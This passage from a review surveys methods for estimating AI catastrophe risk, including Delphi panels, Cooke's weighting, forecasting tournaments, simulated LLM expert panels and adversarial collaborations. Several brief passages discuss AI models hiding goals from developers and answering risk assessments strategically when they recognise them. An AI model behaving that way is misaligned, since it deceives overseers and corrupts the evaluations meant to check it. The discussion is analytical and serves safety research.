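Workshop participants doubted that more detail would help while data are so sparse, because a complicated model can seem precise even when its inputs are guesses. A model that covers only selected scenarios may also give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be enough to compare two safety measures, but not to certify that a system is safe.

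Workshop participants nearly reached a consensus that the field needs several models built on different assumptions. If the models give similar answers, people can be more confident in the result, and if they don't, the difference shows which assumptions matter. The models may also give different estimates of a risk and still rank the possible safety measures in the same order. Soares and Carlsmith could use this approach without first agreeing on whether to list the steps to catastrophe or to survival.

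Participants also wanted modellers to record the evidence behind each assumption and to revise the assumption after important developments, such as the release of a much more capable AI. Both practices would have helped Cottier and Shah's readers, who could not always tell why an arrow was there or whether the diagram was out of date.

Researchers can't check a model of catastrophe against past catastrophes of the same kind, and waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model instead. In one kind of experiment, novice hackers attempt a challenge with an AI's help, and researchers measure how much the AI improves their performance. Modellers can then compare the result with the figure they assumed for that step. Carlsmith's later premises are harder to test this way, because no safe experiment can show whether a trillion dollars of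 damage would escalate into permanent disempowerment.

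## Delphi panels and structured expert elicitation

People who model AI catastrophe need numbers for steps that no experiment can measure, and they usually get them from experts. In an ordinary meeting, experts may defer to whoever is most senior or sounds most confident. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. It has four parts:

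- Anonymity: panellists don't know who gave which answer, so they can't defer to a famous name, and they can change their own answer without losing face.
- Rounds: everyone answers the same questions at least twice.
- Feedback: between rounds, a facilitator shows the panel how the answers were distributed and what reasons people gave for high and low ones.
- Aggregation: after the last round, the facilitator combines the answers by a fixed rule, such as taking the median. Nobody has to endorse the result.

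In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND described an early trial of the Delphi method. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 after five rounds, but nobody could check whether the true number was in the narrower range.

### One question over two rounds

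Suppose seven panellists estimate the probability that, by the end of 2030, auditors will find that a widely used AI model has been hiding a goal from its developers. These numbers are invented:

| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 15% | Had thought that only outside auditors counted |
| B | 5% | 10% | None given |
| C | 10% | 20% | Learned that auditors had already found planted goals |
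| D | 20% | 25% | None given |
| E | 30% | 30% | No change |
| F | 50% | 40% | None given |
| G | 80% | 75% | None given |
| Median | 20% | 25% | |
| Middle half of the panel | 5–50% | 15–40% | |

The median rises by 5 points, and the middle half of the answers narrows from 45 points to 25. But only A and C gave a reason for changing their answers. If the others had kept their first answers, the median would have stayed at 20% and the middle half would have narrowed only to 35 points. Half of the narrowing therefore came from people who moved towards the group without saying why.

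The choice of aggregate matters too. The final mean is 31%, six points above the median, because G's estimate of 75% raises it. But G may be the only person who is right, so a good facilitator reports G's reasons alongside the median.

### Adding discussion or weights

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), experts make private estimates before and after a group discussion. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The facilitator circulates the anonymous results, and the group discusses them to share evidence and check that everyone has read the question the same way. The facilitator doesn't ask the experts to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

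A discussion would probably have exposed A's misreading within minutes. But in a discussion people know who is arguing for what, so a confident speaker can influence the second estimates even though they are private.

Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values make four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p, and call the shares that actually occur over N questions s. The test statistic is

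2N × KL(s ‖ p)

where KL is the divergence used to calculate VOI, here summed over four intervals and with natural logarithms. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would give a well-calibrated expert a statistic at least this large. Each expert's weight is then

weight ∝ calibration score × information score

The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

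Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. For the first, the true answers fall into the four intervals 1, 8, 10 and 1 times, close to the expected 1, 9, 9 and 1, so the calibration score is 0.97. The second gives very narrow ranges, and the true answers fall into each interval five times. Half of the answers are outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them, and the calibration score is about 0.0001. The narrow ranges raise the second expert's information score, but not nearly enough to compensate.

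### Accuracy and conformity

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In 12 studies, Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi panels were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists judging a new technology.

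The evidence for the two variants comes from more realistic questions. Hemming and colleagues (2018) used IDEA with 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round improved on the first. Colson and Cooke (2017) compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 studies, using seed questions they had held back when calculating the weights. Cooke's weights had the better combined score in 26 of the studies because they gave narrower ranges, although their calibration was somewhat worse than that of equal weights.

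Critics, including Harold Sackman in a 1974 report for RAND itself, argue that Delphi panellists' estimates may converge because of conformity. Panellists can see the group's middle estimate, and moving towards it is easier than defending an unusual answer. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) examined the written reasons from a panel on AI-assisted ransomware. Between rounds, a measure of the spread in the human panellists' estimates fell from 0.73 to 0.55. They had moved towards the panel's average but seldom mentioned it in their reasons, so a facilitator who read only the reasons would have missed its influence.

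One defence of Delphi is that anonymity removes the strongest social pressures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add that repeated rounds remove disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions or hasty reasoning. A made this kind of error in the example.

Moving towards the group can be rational for a Delphi panellist. By the logic of Aumann's theorem, panellists should treat each other's estimates as evidence, even without hearing the reasons behind them. But if they have all read the same papers, their estimates contain much less information than independent ones would. The panel becomes more accurate only if the people who are most wrong move furthest. A narrower spread of estimates doesn't show whether that happened, so anyone who uses a Delphi result should look at the spread in the first round as well as the last.

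### A panel of 272 experts on AI risks

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. They invited people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, contacted professional networks and let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited through the database and nominations, 20% completed the survey.

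The study covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. The experts chose which risks to rate based on what they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were, and how much responsibility each kind of actor had. Finally, every expert picked up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns.

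Between rounds, participants saw histograms of the ratings, the anonymous comments, and AI-generated summaries of the comments. Some said the comments changed their minds. One raised their rating of education's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable after considering how schools' tutoring and grading tools could spread one another's errors. Another read the comments on unreliable systems and kept their original ratings.

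These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

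The severity scores are so close that the order within the top five means little. AI misalignment was just outside this group, with about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and 9% with mitigations. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

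"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. This is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, and it covers such different outcomes that vague criteria are a problem here too. Six experts who tested the survey objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. They didn't change the level below, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

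The panel's greatest concerns only partly matched the severity ranking. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of participants), then power centralisation (23.5%). But excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and 20th by severity. Participants could choose any of the 24 risks as concerns but rated severity only within their own field, which may explain some of the difference.

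The experts judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable to the risks, and rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable industries. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Where the panel still disagreed

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of responses were within one point of the median and a minimum share were exactly on it. The methods section gives that share as more than 60%, but the supplement gives it as more than 50%. Consensus was common only at the extremes. The panel reached it on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale may account for some of this, because panelists who consider a group extremely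 vulnerable can only choose 5, the top rating, even if they disagree about how extreme the vulnerability is.

On severity, participants disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical base rates, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. In the last round of feedback on misalignment, some participants expected AI systems to be capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure by 2030, and others denied that AI has goals of its own. Much the same positions divide the podcast guests and the alignment researchers.

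Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about vulnerability, but that the disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. On discriminatory AI, for instance, one participant couldn't see how to hold the companies that supply computing power responsible without giving up users' privacy. Another considered these companies highly responsible because they control which models and bias checks customers can use.

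Written feedback also failed to clear up some misunderstandings. After three rounds, the experts still had not settled whether a question about AI welfare referred to harm to AI systems or to people, which a short conversation might have resolved. The researchers left the ratings for that question out of their main figures.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" the disagreements about catastrophe, and suggest that adversarial collaboration may resolve some of them. By the standards set out earlier, the study showed where experts disagree and gave outsiders a useful summary of their opinions. It can't show whether the estimates are accurate, and the researchers warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

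### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried a design that pushed participants much harder to engage with each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters would wait too long to learn whether they were right.

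The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally saw another team's forecasts and reasoning before making their last changes. Each team wrote a summary of the arguments its members had made.

The institute offered prizes for persuasive written reasons and also paid for accuracy. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored in time to pay the forecasters, so for questions beyond 2030, participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more the closer they came. The institute calls this reciprocal scoring.

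The groups gave these median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population to below 5,000, according to the Forecasting Research Institute:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

These figures come from the end of the tournament, after months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that neither side had materially changed the other's views. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's 2023 study of the same dispute.

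Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the announcement, one said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by then. They also never felt connected to their teammates, "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated topics. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Anonymity protects panellists from pressure, but it may also have made the experts easier to ignore. Many participants also dropped out, including 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters according to one commenter.

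The disagreement extended beyond AI, so the format is probably not the whole explanation. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that the participants differed about how fragile the world is. The disagreement was also not mainly about when AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it. This comparison is rough because the conditional question defined extinction less precisely.

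The two groups agreed more about what to do than about the probability. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks. They did not need to resolve their disagreement to make that decision.

### Who counts as an expert

No one has a track record of predicting human extinction, so the choice of panel largely determines the estimate. In the tournament, replacing AI experts with superforecasters would have cut the estimated risk of extinction by 2100 to about an eighth of the AI experts' figure.

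Both groups have weaknesses. There is little evidence that superforecasters' skill at short-range questions extends to technical subjects or distant dates. Specialists know the subject, but people who think a risk is imaginary are unlikely to spend a career studying it. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought useful estimates require people who understand both AI and the particular danger, such as biological weapons, and said very few people do.

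Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting others' opinions, was an attempt to identify the better forecasters. People with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. But superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so the scores may partly measure how well people know that community. Reciprocal scoring also can't reveal an error that everyone shares.

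Cooke's seed questions would be a more objective test, but analysts can write them only about things they can measure soon. An expert who estimates next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into whether a superintelligence would seize power. The tournament's short-range questions help only a little, because both groups underestimated AI progress on many that have since resolved.

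The form of a question can matter more than the choice of panel. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, which may have contributed. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested this. If a whole panel shares such a bias, further rounds won't remove it.

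### Simulated experts

Experts are expensive as well as scarce, and consulting them takes time. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts several years. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested panels made up entirely of language models. They gave one model five different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona made an estimate with reasons, a model acting as facilitator summarised the answers, and the personas revised their estimates.

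To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents perform cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and had the personas estimate it from the others in a single round. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But when the researchers withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became almost useless, so the accuracy depended on what the models already knew about each agent.

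The simulated panels also gave answers similar to those of human experts on many questions. Two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with an AI's help, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one of the panels by only 5 points. The simulated and human panels differed more on questions that required extrapolation. The models' median estimates of how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under high warming were about half the human median.

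Simulated panels can help with unclear questions because they are easy to rerun, whereas a human panel has to reconvene. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of how much a victim would pay were far below the human ones. The question was about victims who do pay, but the models' reasoning showed that most personas had multiplied the average payment by the 30% chance that a victim pays at all. The researchers reworded the question and ran it again, and most of the gap disappeared.

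However, five personas are not five independent experts. On the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. The same persona running on two different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. The final spread within one model's panel is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first round and differences between models instead. The same problem could affect a panel of AI judges in debate.

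Jackson and colleagues raise further doubts. A model's estimates reflect its training data, which cover some subjects much better than others. Accuracy on benchmark scores doesn't show that a model can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and human panels disagree too much to provide a reliable standard for comparison. Policymakers may also trust human experts more, even where models perform equally well. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining simulated estimates with human oversight.

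Their most serious concern is circularity, since the systems estimating the danger are built the same way as the systems being assessed. More capable models may recognise that they are in a risk assessment and answer strategically. An AI with a hidden goal would have a reason to give a low probability that auditors will find a hidden goal, and so would every other persona running on the same model.

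## Adversarial collaboration in the sciences

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree produce new evidence together, whereas a Delphi panel collects what experts already believe. Saeri and colleagues suggested adversarial collaboration as a next step. Most of the method's track record comes from psychology, where opponents can usually run an experiment.

Scientists who disagree in print tend to exchange a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought this was inefficient and promoted joint research instead. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already used it. Latham and Erez had obtained very different results on whether people perform better when they help set their own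 goals. With Locke mediating, they ran joint experiments, published in 1988, and traced much of the difference to how they had assigned goals to participants who did not help set them. Erez's experimenters had only stated the goal, while Latham's had also explained the reason for it.

### Kahneman's procedure

The 2001 article includes a protocol that Kahneman had drafted and that he and his co-authors revised after trying it:

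1. The opponents agree on the question. If their differences are deep, they ask a colleague they both trust to be the arbiter, who collects the data and settles disagreements about procedure.
2. They design a first study that both accept as an informative test.
3. Before they see any data, each says what results would change their mind, at least to some extent, and how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter records the answers.
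4. They assume that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
5. They publish a single article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions, and each side states its remaining view in a separate discussion of limited length.

The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating, so neither side can suppress a result it dislikes.

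Writing down predictions matters because people can nearly always find a fault in an experiment that went against them. Alice and Bob guarded against this by each saying how many models the auditors would have to catch. Mayo's *Severity and adversarial collaborations* quotes another argument for the method from Ceci and colleagues, that each side has a strong motive to test the other's predictions severely.

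### The conjunction fallacy

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people judged that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That judgment cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Later studies asked how many women like Linda fit each description. Ralph Hertwig argued that people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" as covering both groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues to the party". He predicted that the error would disappear with the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Both expected it to disappear if "who are" replaced "and are".

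Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each student saw only one of the descriptions, so nobody could compare them and notice the error. In some experiments the students also judged unrelated "filler" descriptions, such as high school teachers. These were the average estimates out of 100 women:

| Description | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers, ranked first |
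|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

In the first experiment, Kahneman correctly predicted the result for "and are", but neither man did for "who are". Hertwig then proposed removing the filler, and the error disappeared with both of his wordings, which Kahneman called "a complete surprise". Kahneman proposed adding more fillers, and the error with "and are" returned.

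They still disagreed about why. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had refuted the ambiguity explanation, and that people reason more carefully when they judge a description on its own. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity had mattered less in those experiments, but pointed out that the fillers in the third had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 and barely changed the one for "and are", so an experimenter could create the error by choosing the right fillers. Both acknowledged limits to their original claims. In a 2021 replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues again found the error with Linda, but not with a second character, James. They found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

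### Expert intuition

Kahneman and Gary Klein collaborated by arguing for several years, without running a new experiment. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Kahneman had studied confident judgments that turned out to be wrong, including his own predictions, as a young army psychologist, about which recruits would make good officers. They published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* in 2009.

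Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. An expert's confidence does not indicate whether the conditions hold.

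Much of the original dispute disappeared because Klein and Kahneman had been studying different experts. They wrote that they still differed in their attitudes and in how they felt about words such as "bias". But they ran no test, so readers have only Klein and Kahneman's judgment that the conditions are the right ones.

### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey and reported that everyday happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in 1.7 million reports that about 33,000 employed Americans had made on their phones. Happiness kept rising by about the same amount with each doubling of income.

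Killingsworth and Kahneman published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023, again with Mellers as arbiter. They suspected that the plateau was real but limited to an unhappy minority. They could test this with Killingsworth's existing data because his participants had rated their feelings on a continuous scale.

Among roughly the least happy 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among people in the middle of the range it rose steadily, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000. Killingsworth had missed the plateau because the levelling off in the least happy group and the faster rise in the happiest group cancelled out in the average. Kahneman and Deaton had overstated it because they asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people gave the happy answer, so the survey could distinguish degrees of unhappiness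 but not of happiness.

This is the clearest success among these cases. The two men explained both earlier results and agreed on what each had got wrong.

### Theories of consciousness

Cogitate, the largest adversarial collaboration so far, tested two theories of how the brain produces consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts form a unified whole, and its proponents locate this mainly towards the back of the brain.

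Proponents of both theories and a neutral consortium agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. They then showed images to 256 people for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity by three methods, including electrodes inside the skull. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results, which were mixed:

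| Measurement | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | Best at the back | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both, but only some features in the prefrontal cortex |
| Activity while the image stays on | Sustained at the back | Prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Sustained at the back; generally no burst when the image disappeared |
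| Synchronised activity | Sustained within the back | Brief, between prefrontal and visual areas | Not sustained within the back; some between frontal and visual areas |

The missing burst is hard to dismiss as a measurement failure because, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out, the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared. The consortium still declined to declare a winner. Proponents of IIT emphasised the two predictions that had succeeded, and proponents of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data.

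In September 2023, a few months after the team announced its first results and before the paper came out, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes 2023 as a particularly low point in the debate. The signatories complained that the experiments tested predictions with little logical connection to IIT's core. The advance agreement therefore did little to bind people who had not taken part in it.

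Their complaint points to a general problem with the method. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on another adversarial collaboration, explains that researchers need a test for which every theory makes a prediction. Such a test may concern something peripheral to the theories. Some proponents may also need extra assumptions to make any prediction at all, and if that prediction fails, they can give up an assumption and keep the theory. Researchers have continued testing the two rival theories anyway. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both in monkeys and mice.

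### Political ideology and rigid beliefs

Opponents can also agree on a study's design and result but disagree about what the result means. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs, left and right are equally rigid, or the extremes are more rigid than the centre.

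The researchers began with 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected any that one of them considered flawed. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. After a pretest to find statements and sources that favoured neither side, they ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants in total. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, saw evidence for them and rated them again. A moderator who had not helped design the studies analysed the data.

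In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points towards the evidence on average and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. Across both studies, people one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less, and people one standard deviation more politically extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less, depending on the measure.

The team agreed that these effects were very small but had deliberately not set a minimum size for an effect to matter. Believers in conservative rigidity could therefore point to the effects' consistent direction, and believers in symmetry to how close they were to zero. A threshold fixed in advance would have made it harder for both sides to claim support, though they might never have agreed on one. The strict selection of measures also limited the result, which applies only to the measure that survived.

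### An AI-assisted collaboration

People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belong to a minority. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which participants overestimated Black faces more than White ones when each made up 25% of the display. The dispute was over whether people overestimate a group more when it is also a minority in their own community.

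Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used large language models to extract and organise the competing claims, which helped the team identify the central disagreements. The models also generated initial experimental designs, which the human collaborators refined into two preregistered experiments. These experiments varied both the ethnicity of the minority in the display and the ethnicity of the participants' communities.

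People overestimated the size of minority groups in general, and did so more when the group was also a minority where they lived. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. This is better evidence of convergence than most adversarial collaborations provide, but it doesn't show that the AI caused it, because Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did not compare their procedure with an unassisted one. A clear experimental result might have persuaded both camps anyway. They suggest that AI can make collaboration easier to start and make it seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. It will only seem fairer if both sides believe the model is impartial.

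A more ambitious system also uses AI for the opponents. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a simulation in which language-model agents represent three theories of how people categorize things. The system writes candidate models as programs, chooses experiments by how much information they should provide, and repeats the process as results come in. The agents have no reputations to protect, which removes one obstacle to agreement, but any agreement between them would still have to persuade the human theorists.

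### How often participants change their minds

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects. Asked whether either side had changed its views, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said that the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. One arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't warranted it because both sides had usually been exaggerating.

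Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project and rated the result more highly. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects, nearly all of which had been published or were close to completion. They found one project whose members had given up on a joint paper and published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Other failures may never have been made public. The survey also relied on people's memories of their own open-mindedness, so before-and-after measurements like those in the AI-assisted study are more informative.

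### Conditions for success

The income study had several advantages over Cogitate. The data already existed, the claim concerned only the shape of one curve for people at different levels of happiness, and the rival accounts made different predictions about that curve. The opponents in Cogitate also made narrow predictions, but those predictions had to serve as tests of whole theories of consciousness. The rigidity study had plentiful data and predictions that differed in direction, but no agreed way to decide whether a tiny difference counted.

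An effective arbiter also seems to help. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side in separate email threads and kept busy people to deadlines. One hid the experimental conditions from herself until she had analysed the data and written up the results. But Mellers was the arbiter in both the Linda and income studies, so those two successes may be partly due to her skill. With so few cases and no comparison group, nobody can say how much each condition contributes to success.

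### Claims about future AI

Some disputes about AI meet these conditions. Alice and Bob could run their audit of twenty models now, and they predict different results. But the claims that divide Leike and MIRI concern systems that do not exist. Any test on current models would need an extra assumption about how far results from weak systems apply to strong ones. The loser could then reject that assumption, as a theorist of consciousness can.

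Adversarial collaboration may also be too slow for AI research. Almost two years passed between Cogitate's first announcement and the published paper, and AI systems can change enough in that time to make a result outdated. Opponents cannot rely on expert intuition instead. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, researchers may develop reliable intuitions about training current models, but nobody has had repeated feedback on superintelligence. An arbiter is easier to find, though few people may have both sides' trust in a field where some researchers suspect others of self-deception. The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI risk relied on forecasts and discussion instead of a joint experiment.

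McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose a procedure for disputes that experiments can't readily settle. One person is the advocate of a theory and the other its critic:

1. They identify the theory's weak points and try to agree on what would answer the critic's concerns or require a revision.
2. The critic states the strongest version of the theory in their own words and practises defending it, while the advocate checks for mistakes.
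3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they apply to that version.
4. The advocate responds using only ideas already published in defence of the theory. They repeat the last two steps as often as necessary.
5. They finish when the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs revision.

McQueen and Müller developed the procedure by criticising each other's theories. In one project, Müller questioned McQueen's proposal that consciousness plays a part in quantum physics. With a neutral mediator, they built a minimal test case and found that the proposal needed surprisingly many extra terms in its equations. The paper from the other project, *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), examines Müller's theory that first-person states are more fundamental than the physical world.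 It leaves readers to decide whether Müller's new arguments meet the objections.

Their standard for success is a substantial new insight, which is easier to reach than agreement but is weak evidence about whether the theory is true. The participants also judge for themselves whether they have met this standard. Still, the second step addresses the point at which Ngo and Yudkowsky stalled in 2021. Ngo could have tried to state Yudkowsky's argument that scientific ability and the ability to take over the world share a deep core, with Yudkowsky correcting him until he got it right. If that had failed, they would at least have learned which part of the argument Yudkowsky could not convey.

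## Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 study partly to answer critics of its earlier tournament, who suspected that the two sides had barely engaged with each other's arguments. The study brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

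The disagreement in the study was mostly between generalist forecasters and concerned experts, rather than among alignment researchers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts from the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Even Leike would probably have belonged in the concerned group alongside MIRI's leaders, judging by his 2023 estimate of the risk.

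### Recruitment and tasks

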